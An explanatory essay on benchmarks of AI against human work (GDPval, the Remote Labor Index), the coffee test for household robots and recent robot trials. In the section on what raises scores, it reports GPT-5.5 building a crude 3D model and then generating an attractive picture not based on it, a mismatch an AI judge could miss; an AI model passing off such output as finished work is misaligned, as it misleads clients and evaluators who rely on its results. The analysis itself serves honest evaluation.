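OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, a month before the Remote Labor Index. Its researchers took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in those sectors with high total wages and mostly computer-based work. The occupations include lawyers, software developers, mechanical engineers and registered nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

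A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan. It comes with reference files, and the result is usually a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a person's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or whether they are equally good. The usual headline score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties.

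At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%. The fact that a rival's model came first is some reassurance that OpenAI did not design the test to favor its own models. OpenAI later reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and about 85% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

GPT-5.5's score of 85% on GDPval means that in 85% of comparisons a professional thought its document was at least as good as the one a person had written. The score doesn't measure how much of the work in these occupations GPT-5.5 can do. GDPval covers the documents that nurses write, for example, but not the care they give.

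Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to compare expensive models, but it can't answer Nilsson's question, which requires including the jobs where AI makes little difference.

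### Why the two measures disagree

The same models get very different scores on the two benchmarks.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Score of GPT-5 | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Score of GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | about 85% |
| Typical work | Designs, videos, 3D models, games | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average time for a person | 28.9 hours | About 7 hours |
| Judges | Trained evaluators who know which work is the AI's | Professionals in the same occupation, who are not told |
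| Question to the judges | Would a reasonable client accept it, and is it as good as the professional's? | Is it better, as good or worse? |

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, attributes the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results to the content and context of the tasks. Content is probably the larger factor. GDPval consists mostly of the research and writing that language models are best at, while the Remote Labor Index leaves out the main writing categories. A model that can write an excellent report may still be unable to notice that the voice and pictures don't match in a video it has made.

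Scores also depend on the size of the project. Both benchmarks give the AI a complete brief, but the Remote Labor Index requires every file that the client paid for, and one bad file can make the whole project fail. An agent that gets each part of a project right 90% of the time will complete a ten-part project correctly only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), if the errors are independent. A measure of whole projects can therefore stay close to zero for years and then rise quickly as agents get a little more reliable at each part.

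GPT-5 also did worse when OpenAI's researchers shortened GDPval's prompts, so that the model had to work out more of the context itself. Much real work begins with an incomplete request, so the scores on both benchmarks probably overstate how well an agent would do with a two-line email from a manager.

The standard of acceptance also affects the results, but its effect is harder to measure. Both benchmarks count ties in the AI's favour, but GDPval's judges only have to find the AI's document no worse than another, even if they wouldn't be happy with either. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work. Its judges know which work is the AI's and have learned to look for typical AI mistakes, which may make them stricter.

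Neither benchmark's headline score shows how a second human professional would do. On GDPval, two equally good professionals would each win half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so a score well above 50% is better than parity. On the Remote Labor Index, an equally good freelancer would presumably score between 50% and 100%, since evaluators would sometimes prefer the original. If that freelancer scored 75%, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be more than half the human score, and an agent could match the freelancer while scoring well below 100%. Paying freelancers to redo a sample of the projects would provide an estimate of the human score.

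The results of a third set of tests, by the research institute Epoch AI, depend heavily on whether partial credit is given. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two in the title, and reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements is still useful to a person who can finish it.

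### What raises or lowers a score

**Leaked tasks.** A model may have seen a test's tasks or answers in training. The risk is greater for GDPval, because OpenAI published the 220 tasks behind its headline scores. The Remote Labor Index has 230 private projects and 10 public ones. Scale Labs states that it uses only the private ones for scoring, but the published scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the public ones appear to count too. Memorising all ten would add at most about four points. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble those in a benchmark, even if the exact projects are secret. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student to the test, and give it as one reason why benchmark scores rise faster than AI's effect on the economy.

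At launch, GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index when it worked through a command line, and 0.8% when it controlled a computer with a mouse and keyboard. In July the Center for AI Safety used a far better set-up. Each agent had a computer with over 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when it needed one. It could spend up to 24 hours on each project, whereas computer-use agents in the original test had a default limit of one hour. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it.

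Some of the rise since 2025 must therefore come from the scaffold, and the published scores don't show how much. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. That is fair for testing what a model can do, but an agent that spent $150 on a project with the median price of $200 would save the client only $50.

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its ratings of earlier models matched human ratings. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 6.25% and 8.33% from human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

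In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and make realistic pictures from it. It built a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still bad at using such software, so an AI judge could miss the mismatch. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval has a milder version of this problem. It agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

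Human evaluators can also be fooled, especially if they have 20 minutes to check work that took a professional 28.9 hours on average. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less and need more time as the AI's work improved. There is therefore somewhat more reason to doubt scores such as 41.3% than the 2.5% at launch, when most failures were easy to see.

The prompt for the Remote Labor Index includes the instruction "Do not ask any questions," though a good freelancer would ask several. This can lower an agent's score, since the agent has to guess what a vague brief means, but it also spares the agent from dealing with a client who changes their mind. Both benchmarks also leave out working with colleagues and physical work.

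They also leave out responsibility for mistakes. The Remote Labor Index includes a measure of how much money clients could save by using AI whenever it succeeds and a person whenever it fails, but the formula leaves out the price of failed attempts. Suppose an agent charges $50 per attempt and succeeds on 41% of projects for which a freelancer charges $200. By the formula, the average cost falls to about $138, a saving of 31%. If the client also pays for failed attempts, the average cost is about $168, a saving of 16%. The client also has to find out which attempts failed, without a professional's version to compare them with. For a building plan, that could require hiring an architect.

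### The objection to testing machines with human tests

The OECD has tried to measure AI with tests made for people. For a 2017 report, it asked computer scientists to judge which questions computers could answer in its survey of adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. In a 2023 follow-up, the experts thought AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions. The method is useful because the OECD knows how well adults in different countries and jobs do on the same questions. Its later work on AI and skills also looked at vocational exams and included contributions from two critics of the approach, Ernest Davis and José Hernández-Orallo.

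Davis's warning that exams skip what nearly every person can do also applies to the O\*NET ratings behind Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate. The ratings describe how much dexterity a dishwasher needs compared with a surgeon, but leave out abilities that both are assumed to have, such as picking up a wet glass.

Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Valencia, has argued for years that a test score means something different for a machine than for a person. A psychologist can infer a person's general ability from a few puzzles because people who do well on some mental tasks tend to do well on others. Nobody has shown that the same holds for machines. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that scored about as well as an average person on several IQ tests but could do nothing else. Hernández-Orallo wants researchers to measure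 the abilities that explain why a system succeeds or fails, so that they can predict how it will do on tasks outside the test.

The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence for his view. Longer projects are generally harder for people, and in coding the same is often true of AI. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rate did not fall as the projects got longer. How difficult a task is for a person is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. For example, a model may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours.

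Supporters of work-based tests have a good reply to Davis. An exam for architects uses a few questions to predict whether the candidate can design a building, and the prediction may fail for a machine. The Remote Labor Index requires the AI agent to produce the design itself. If the project requires an ability that every person has but the agent lacks, the agent will fail. However, this reply works only for abilities that affect the finished files, which excludes noticing that a client is unhappy or refusing a project that would be dangerous to build.

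Mazeika and colleagues have a weaker reply to Hernández-Orallo, which contrasts AI with the electronic calculator. The calculator replaced people but could not do the jobs those people moved on to. An AI that could do all current remote work without overfitting, meaning without having merely adapted to the test, would probably have enough general ability to learn new jobs as well. That may be true, but it applies only to a system that succeeds at everything. An agent that completes 41% of the projects might have four-tenths of the general ability required, or it might be excellent at logos and sound effects and very bad at projects involving buildings.

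New kinds of work would help tell these apart, as they would with the big switch. But the 240 projects are fixed, and most of those with a known date are from the five years before the benchmark came out, so the organisers would have to buy new projects each year.

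## The coffee test and its rules

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval leave out manual work. The coffee test is a small manual task, and it began as a prediction that no machine would ever be able to do it.

### From prediction to test

In July 2007 Steve Wozniak told a Brazilian technology magazine that intelligent machines were coming, but very slowly. He said each robot would do one thing well, "but we never will see a robot that makes a cup ...". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post that quotes the interview at length, includes the steps he had in mind: walking to a house, opening the door, taking a wrong turn and going back, finding the kitchen, and "detecting what might be a coffee machine". He argued that people need 10 or 20 years of life to learn all this. He thought programmers could not write it down for a robot, which would have to learn by watching people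 make coffee.

Charcoal Design objected that a task can be very complex without being impossible to program. Garry Kasparov spent his life learning chess, but Deep Blue didn't have to, because its programmers put what they had learned into the program. Charcoal Design conceded in the same post, however, that engineers can only program what they understand, and that people can't explain how they walk. This partly supports Wozniak, since much of making coffee relies on skills that people have but can't describe.

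Wozniak himself became more hopeful. At a trade show in 2015 he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup, as Weber (2015) reported in *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*

The rules came from J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher associated with the Foresight Institute. He proposed them in October 2009 at a workshop in Tennessee where researchers were drawing up a roadmap to AGI. In his account of the workshop, the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, he called the task a "pons asinorum for embodied AGI", meaning AGI with a body. The Latin phrase means "bridge of asses" and is an old nickname for a theorem in Euclid that weak pupils could not get past. When Adams and colleagues, Hall among them, published the test in 2012, they called it a Turing test equivalent. Hall's phrase is more modest because it presents the task as a basic hurdle rather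 than proof of human-level intelligence.

### Three sets of rules

In the 2012 version, the testers put a robot at the door of a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to take part, but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot must ring or knock, explain itself to the householder, and enter once invited. It must then find the kitchen, locate the household's own supplies and equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and some steps require it to, but nobody may help it physically.

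Ben Goertzel, a co-author of the 2012 paper, worded the test more loosely in a version that MIRI quotes. The robot has to "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee", which includes identifying the machine, working out what its buttons do, and finding the coffee in the cabinet. This version has no householder to talk to, no rule about whose taste matters, and no ban on physical help. A kitchen with only a stovetop pot doesn't quite fit, because the pot has no buttons. Goertzel's wording is stricter in one respect, because a robot that carried the manual of every coffee machine would satisfy the 2012 rules but wouldn't really be figuring out what the buttons do.

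*The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), a post on an investment blog, quotes a third version, in which a robot makes coffee in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home, "without making any mistakes". The post reports a median expert prediction of 2034 for this test but doesn't identify the experts. Unlike the other two versions, this one sets a pass mark. But it doesn't require the robot to use the equipment it finds, so a robot with a built-in coffee machine could pass. It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. Any guest may open the wrong cupboard while looking for the cups, and Wozniak counted going the wrong way and turning back as part of the job.

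### What the robot has to do

The 2012 protocol has roughly ten steps. Some of the complications below come from Adams and colleagues, who listed example tasks for the test.

| Step | What the robot needs | Possible complication |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ring or knock | To recognise a bell or a knocker and reach it | It is at the wrong door |
| 2. Explain itself and enter | Speech and some manners | Nobody is home, or the householder has second thoughts |
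| 3. Get to the kitchen | To follow a guide or a pointing finger | A dog lies in the corridor |
| 4. Ask how the householder takes coffee | To know which questions matter | The answer is "the usual" |
| 5. Find coffee, filter and cup | To search cupboards and recognise packets | The coffee is in an unlabelled tin |
| 6. Work out the equipment | Knowledge of how coffee machines work | A part is missing |
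| 7. Add water | To control force and judge levels | The tap is stiff |
| 8. Add coffee and start | To measure and to press or turn controls | The scoop is lost |
| 9. Pour, with milk or sugar | To adjust its movements while watching the liquid | The jug drips |
| 10. Serve in another room | To carry a full cup and avoid people | Someone has closed the door |

If a coffee pot is missing a part, the robot needs some physical reasoning to tell whether the pot will still work. A drip pot works without its top, but a percolator does not. Adams and colleagues suggest that a robot could work this out by simulating the physics or by generalising from pots it has seen before.

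Each ability in the table is its own research field, in which researchers usually give the machine a defined problem, such as grasping a cup on a table. In a stranger's kitchen, however, the robot, in the paper's words, "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". If the jug is not under the machine, the robot has to notice that this matters, guess that the jug may be in the dishwasher, and see that it needs washing. Foresight Institute's *AI*, another of Hall's posts, distinguishes skills, such as pouring coffee, from meta-skills, such as recognising which skill suits the situation. Much of the coffee test's difficulty lies in the meta-skills.

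Errors compound in the coffee test, as they do in the multi-part projects of the Remote Labor Index. If a robot has a 95% chance of success at each of the ten steps and its errors are independent, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It would need about a 99% chance at each step to finish the job in 90% of homes.

Real errors are not independent, which can help the robot. If poor lighting makes it fail at the cupboard, the cup and the machine, the three errors spoil the test in one home instead of three. Recovering from errors helps more. Suppose the robot notices every error and can undo half of them, but not errors such as smashing a jug. If it retries the step once after undoing an error, its success rate over the ten steps rises from 60% to about 77%.

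### How to fake a pass

Adams and colleagues wrote that the test "would be extremely difficult to cheat" because of the cost. Engineers could give a robot a database of every coffee machine ever made, but programming the movements for each machine in each kitchen would cost far too much, so the only affordable method would be to build a robot that learns. In an earlier post for Foresight Institute readers, Hall admitted that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but noted that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper.

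The argument shows that cheating would be a bad way to make a useful product, but not that it would be a bad way to win a prize or attract investors, since one convincing demonstration may be worth millions. The rules also have several gaps.

The householder must be a stranger to the team, but the team could still map the home beforehand by studying a floor plan or sending someone to scan the kitchen the day before. Google's early driverless cars relied on high-precision road maps in a similar way. Drawing the address at random an hour before the test would prevent such mapping.

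Someone could also steer the robot from another room, which researchers who study how people use computers call a Wizard of Oz experiment. The ban on physical help doesn't clearly rule this out, and elsewhere in the same paper Adams and colleagues allow hidden human help. In their school scenario, staff may secretly recognise speech and gestures on behalf of a virtual student who joins a real class.

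Cutting the robot's radio link would stop a remote operator, but it could also stop a robot that has no operator and runs its software on another computer. *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (2018) describes a project to build an AGI in a small humanoid robot called NAO. The robot's internal processing sometimes took up to 90% of its computing power, so all of the project's own computation ran on a separate machine, which required such a link. An inspector would therefore have to check what is at the other end of the link. Remote operation is also useful as a control. If a person can make the coffee through the robot's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough, and a failure without that person points to the software.

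The choice of homes matters at least as much. A capsule machine reduces steps 6 to 8 to inserting a capsule and pressing a button, and instant coffee is easier still. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of tidy, modern kitchens and 30% of the rest, and a quarter of all kitchens are tidy and modern. Its success rate across all kitchens is 45%, but a company that tests it only in tidy, modern ones can report 90%. Even an honest organiser can't remove this bias entirely, because people who let a robot into their home may well have tidier kitchens or fewer dogs than those who refuse.

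Speeding up a film tenfold can also make a 90-minute attempt look as if it took nine minutes, and a cut can remove a spill or a person who put the cup within reach. The 2012 rules set no time limit, so a slow robot would still pass, but viewers should know how long it took. In his post on the state of AI, Hall remarked that people had long claimed their robots could do this sort of thing, but he doubted that any robot of the time came close. An unbroken film at normal speed, made by someone outside the team, would prevent most of these tricks.

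In the hardest case, which involves no deception, a company records people making coffee in thousands of homes and trains a robot only on those recordings. Hall's economic argument assumed that a robot able to learn to make coffee would also be able to learn "any similar domestic chore". That follows if the robot itself does the learning. But if the company trains it in a data centre before it leaves the factory, the robot may be unable to make tea when the householder asks. The company could teach it to make tea too, but would do so by collecting more recordings.

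Adams and colleagues guess that a ten-year-old could learn to make coffee in the vast majority of kitchens after a week of demonstrations and practice in various homes. At five homes a day, that is 35 lessons. A robot that needed 100,000 recordings would have taken far more examples to reach the same result. Testers could measure this difference by setting a second chore on the spot, such as making tea or wiping up spilled milk, and recording how much instruction the robot needs.

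### How many homes

The 2012 rules don't specify how many homes the robot must visit or how often it may fail, and a single success proves little. A robot that works 60% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding in three homes out of three (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). If its makers run that three-home test five times and publish only the best result, their chance of reporting a perfect score rises to about 70%.

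A better rule starts from the reliability the robot is supposed to show. Let this be 90%, a reasonable reading of "the vast majority of homes". If the robot's true success rate were 90% or lower, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be at most 0.9ⁿ. For 28 homes this is 5.2%, and for 29 homes it is 4.7%. A robot that succeeds in 29 randomly chosen homes out of 29 has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, that it is at least 90% reliable. Other standards work the same way:

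| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Successes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

By the same reasoning, the three perfect homes in the version that Gunz quotes show a reliability of only about 37% or more.

The 29-home rule is strict. A robot that is 90% reliable would pass less than 5% of the time, and a robot needs a true success rate of about 97.6% to have an even chance of passing. If the task has ten independent steps, that rate requires almost 99.8% success at each one. Testers who find this too harsh can use 46 homes and allow one failure, which supports the same conclusion.

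Testers must choose the number of homes before they begin, and they can't restart the count after a failure. They also have to decide how to score a home where making coffee was impossible. If nobody answers the door, or the only pot is a percolator with a missing part, the robot should leave or explain the problem. The fairest approach is probably to score that response separately and draw another home.

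### What a pass would show

A robot that passed under these rules could see well enough to work in cluttered rooms, handle objects it had never touched, and use common sense to cope when something was missing. Adams and colleagues compare the task to what most ten-year-olds can do reliably with a little experience. The comparison applies only to this chore, since a ten-year-old can also follow a story, make friends and learn long division.

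The coffee test leaves most cognitive work untested, so a pass would not show whether a robot could do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list, such as paralegal or financial examiner. Adams and colleagues treat it as only one of seven scenarios. They thought a developer could claim to be "almost there" only with a system that performed well on 90% of a long list of human abilities, in several scenarios. MIRI gave the test more weight, suggesting that perhaps we should consider a robot that passed Goertzel's version to have general intelligence.

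A Charcoal Design post had already given a reason to doubt this. Wozniak had remarked that a pet is smarter than any computer, and the post agreed that dogs find their way around the world better than any robot of the time, though a dog can never learn chess. It concluded that engineers might one day build machines that navigate streets and recognise people as well as a dog does without solving the harder problem of general intelligence. A dog could not pass the coffee test, which includes conversation and tools, but a skilled household robot could still be a specialist.

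*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes a five-level scale for robots, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. The levels run from helping with a few elementary tasks to performing open-ended ones independently. A robot that made perfect coffee and did nothing else would stay near the bottom, because the upper levels require handling tasks of every kind.

### Whether human-level ability needs a body

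Software without a body can't take the coffee test. Whether that is a flaw in the software or in the test depends on whether a machine needs a body to become intelligent and whether physical skill is part of what "human-level" means, two questions that people often confuse.

*The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* claims that advanced AGI may be achievable only if researchers let the program act as an agent in the natural environment, so that its concepts rest on what it senses. Adams and colleagues report a similar argument, that human intelligence develops inside a complex body with many inborn abilities and AGI may have to follow the same path. To avoid waiting for such a body, they proposed that researchers could temporarily replace vision and fine movement with stand-ins. Some of their scenarios, such as working through a school reading curriculum, need no body.

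Events since then favour the people who did not wait, because language models have learned without bodies to pass the Turing test and to complete some freelance projects as well as a professional. Defenders of embodiment can reply that the models learned from text and images made by people with bodies, and so gained the experience second-hand. That is a fair point about where the knowledge came from, but it also means that a machine can acquire a good deal of it without a body of its own.

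Whether "human-level intelligence" should include physical skill is a question about meaning, which is harder to settle with evidence. A person paralysed from the neck down could not pass the coffee test, but nobody would conclude that they lack human-level intelligence. This is a strong reason not to make physical skill a condition of intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* bases its framework on human cognition, and under that kind of definition a body matters only as far as thinking requires one.

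But many definitions of AGI concern work instead of thought, and those that exclude physical tasks need to justify doing so. *Unsocial Intelligence* finds the exclusion mysterious, because physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than other tasks. It calls the choice value-laden because it rests on assumptions about which tasks are valuable. A company that announces AGI because its software does office work has in effect decided that the work of cleaners and home aides doesn't count. Earlier researchers did not exclude physical tasks. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

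Brooks avoids the choice by asking for both kinds of ability. One of his applications is a robot that cares for an elderly person at home and adapts to the house, the family and the person's changing needs over the years. The other is a planner that needs no body and might design a dialysis ward, including its layout, staff and equipment. Using both is more useful in practice than a single verdict on AGI, because a hospital planning a ward and a family seeking help at home need to know different things.

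## Robots in homes they have never seen

None of the best-documented trials of household robots up to November 2026 includes a pass of the coffee test, whether independently observed or claimed by a company. Robots have tidied living rooms and made beds in homes they had never seen. One gathered up bags of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen but didn't brew any. A robot may have passed the test with less publicity, but it would be far ahead of the ones described below.

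Epoch AI surveyed household robots before the largest of these trials and sorted chores into five categories, from "early research stage" to commercial use. It put cooking a simple meal in the lowest category and cleaning a kitchen in the second. Folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom were in the third, because robots in controlled conditions had done most of what these chores require. Making coffee is more like the kitchen chores, since it involves using appliances, handling liquids and doing several steps in the right order.

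### Thirty rented homes

In posts on X, Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the California robotics company Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid robot to work in them. Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls the robot, had no training data from any of these homes. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the rules for three chores before it started:

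- **Tidying a living room:** the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
- **Folding towels:** the four corners of each towel had to end up within an inch of each other, in at most three minutes.
- **Making a bed:** the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth. The limit was a minute per pillow and per side of the duvet.

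The robot got no credit for finishing only part of a chore, and a run failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure used the same fixed version of the network in all 30 homes for each chore. It also set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the test, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Levi's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A second network, trained the same way but without Figure's large collection of human video, succeeded in about 9% of attempts (Levi gives 8.3%).

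Figure calls the result zero-shot, meaning it was achieved without training data or adjustment for the particular place or task. Here the term applies to the homes and objects but not to the three chores, which the robot had practised elsewhere. The result is still a clear advance on Figure's previous network, Helix 02, which relied on data from the places where the robot would later work.

A 56% success rate under the all-or-nothing rule requires much higher accuracy on each toy. If the robot succeeded at that rate in living rooms with 14 toys, and its errors were independent, it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. It would still be far from reliable, with only about a one in 18 chance of succeeding in five homes in a row. The coffee test needs a much longer run of successes than that to show 90% reliability.

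The comparison with 9% shows that human video is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the usual starting point. The weaker network started from random values, whereas Helix 02 had started from an existing model, already trained on images and text, that another developer might also use.

All of these numbers come from Figure, and Gulf News notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed them. Figure also chose the homes, and homes offered for rent may be tidier than homes that people live in. Adcock posted four hours of film from the trial, or about 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so the film can show only a small part of the trial unless Figure sped it up a great deal.

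### A language model in a laboratory kitchen

Many humanoid robots use three layers of software. A model that processes images and language decides what to do, a second model trained on robot data turns the decision into movement commands, and a controller keeps the robot balanced while it moves. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Caltech removed the middle layer and let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra call a small library of ready-made skills instead.

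The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung describes the procedure. The researchers first tell the robot, a Unitree G1 about 1.3 metres tall, that it is a kitchen robot and should explore the room. Astra decides where it looks, while cameras and a laser scanner measure the room. The AI uses these data to build a copy of the kitchen in simulation software, which serves as a memory of where things are when they are out of sight. Astra then picks one of five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specifies where to use it. A gaming laptop works out how the arm should move.

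In the first task, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In the second, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it. Nobody told the robot where the medicine was. It searched its stored images, found the correct drawer, opened it with its right hand, handed over the tablets, and threw away a carton with its left hand.

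In a coffee test, it would be fair for a robot to map the kitchen after entering, as this one did, because a human guest also has to look around. But this robot did both tasks in a single laboratory kitchen, and two filmed successes don't provide a success rate. When a grasp misses, the robot tries another grip or moves to a new position, and if that fails it reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan. Astra runs on remote computers, and the robot stands still while Astra works out the next step. Parts of the film, including the failed attempts at the drawer, run at 14 times normal speed. The motors in the robot's fingers overheat with long use, and a robot of this height would have trouble reaching a tin of coffee on a top shelf.

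### Apple's HALO

*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, an Apple system that runs on the same type of robot. HALO has three layers. The first, a model that understands images and language, picks the next subtask, such as "sit on the chair", every two seconds. The second is a network that uses the camera image to plan the next five seconds of movement, about three times a second. The third adjusts the robot's joints 50 times a second, using a depth camera to match its movement to the chair's actual position.

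The robot succeeded in 91% of 360 attempts in six real rooms that Apple had neither scanned nor used in training. In each room, it tried six skills ten times each: walking to a named object, sitting on a chair, stepping sideways through a half-open door, crouching under an obstacle, crawling under one, and pushing a box. Its success rate ranged from 85% for sitting to 100% for crouching. Because the attempts took place in only six rooms, they are weaker evidence about homes in general than 360 attempts in 360 homes would be.

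HALO leaves out most of the coffee test, because the robot never has to pick anything up and uses no tools, taps or appliances. The training environments, which Hu and colleagues describe as a thousand homes, are simulated living rooms, offices and bedrooms, with no kitchens. HALO is better evidence for the early steps of getting through the house and into the right room.

It also reports that, in one real room, a robot completed 70% of 30 attempts at sequences of two or three skills. The robot went through a door and walked to an object in all ten attempts, but crouched under a table, walked to a box and pushed it in only five of ten. In three of the five failures, it came out of the crouch with its head turned away from the box, never saw the box, and went towards other things. A coffee maker on the counter behind the robot could cause the same failure.

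### How training carries over to a new home

These systems work in new places because their developers trained them on a great variety of examples, which they get in three main ways.

**Human video.** Figure collects recordings of everyday activities through a phone app and wearable cameras. Levi reports that more than 86,000 people take part each week and that they add about 35 minutes of video every second. That would be about 50,000 hours a day, or 35 minutes per participant. Figure trains the network first on these recordings, then on examples of each chore from places other than the test homes. It then freezes the network's weights and deploys it.

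Training on video seems to work best for skills that can be learned by watching. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure reported that a robot had learned to navigate from human video, with no data from robots. But a video doesn't record how hard a person squeezes a jug, and a robot's hand is a different shape from a person's. One response, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, is to put cameras in the robot's palms and touch sensors in its fingertips.

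In remote operation, a person steers the robot through a chore while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. The network then learns to produce the same movements from similar images. These recordings fit the robot's body exactly, but each hour of recording takes at least an hour of a person's time.

In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence measured how much each kind of training data helps its model π0.5, which controls wheeled robots with arms. It trained versions of the model that each left out a different data source. All versions kept about 400 hours of data from the type of robot used in the test.

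| Data left out | Success in situations like those in training | Instructions followed in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Images and text from the web | 82% | 80% |
| Data from other types of robot | 67% | 67% |
| Data from fixed robots in many other homes | 57% | 33% |

Data from many other homes helped most, especially in unfamiliar situations. Web data hardly mattered in familiar settings, but elsewhere it helped the robots follow instructions, presumably because web pages mention many objects the robots had never handled. Epoch AI reports that the company's robots have tidied, made beds and wiped kitchen surfaces in homes that were not in the training data, though they often failed on the first try. These results, like Figure's, come from the developer.

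HALO generates its training data in simulation to avoid using people's time to collect it. A person writes down the parts of a task once, for example walking forward, turning around and sitting, and specifies the final pose. A program trained on human motion generates several versions of the movement, and automatic checks discard those in which a foot slides or sinks into the floor. Another program creates a furnished room and fits the movement into it without collisions. The simulator then records what the robot's camera would see, varying the lighting, blur and noise so that the real world will look to the robot like one more variation. The robot learns from these recordings what movement to plan. A separate network learns by trial and error in simulation to carry out the plan without falling over.

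Producing 300 hours of examples this way took 250 powerful graphics processors 48 hours. When Hu and colleagues trained the robot in a single simulated room, it sat down successfully in 43% of attempts in new simulated rooms. The success rate rose to 64% with ten training rooms, 81% with a hundred and 84% with a thousand, so adding more rooms would probably not remove most of the remaining failures. The method can generate endless living rooms, but a person still has to write the task description and poses for each new skill, such as using a percolator.

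Epoch AI argues that a new location may be easier for a robot to handle than an object in an unexpected state, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it. A coffee machine with yesterday's wet filter still inside poses the same kind of problem.

### Where robots would fail at making coffee

Outside organisations have also tested robots, but in simulation or with robot arms at a fixed station, not in people's homes. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had nine AI models control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote code to direct the robot, had five practice runs per task, and was then tested in changed rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. With partial credit it scored 71.0, against 46.1 for GPT-6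 Astra, the version that controls HomeBody.

Grasping was the persistent weakness. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack in total. When the robot did move a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile. The results depend on how realistically the simulator handles contact, and because these are general models that write code for a robot, the results may understate what a network trained specifically for robots, such as Helix 2.5, can do. Even so, the coffee test requires the robot to grasp a packet, a filter, a scoop, a jug and a cup.

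The Helix 2.5, HomeBody and HALO trials include little handling of liquids. Epoch AI describes a video from the Chinese company MindOn in which a Unitree G1 robot waters plants. The robot spilled water on the floor and sometimes poured it on the leaves instead of the soil. Making coffee usually requires pouring water into the machine and then hot coffee into a cup.

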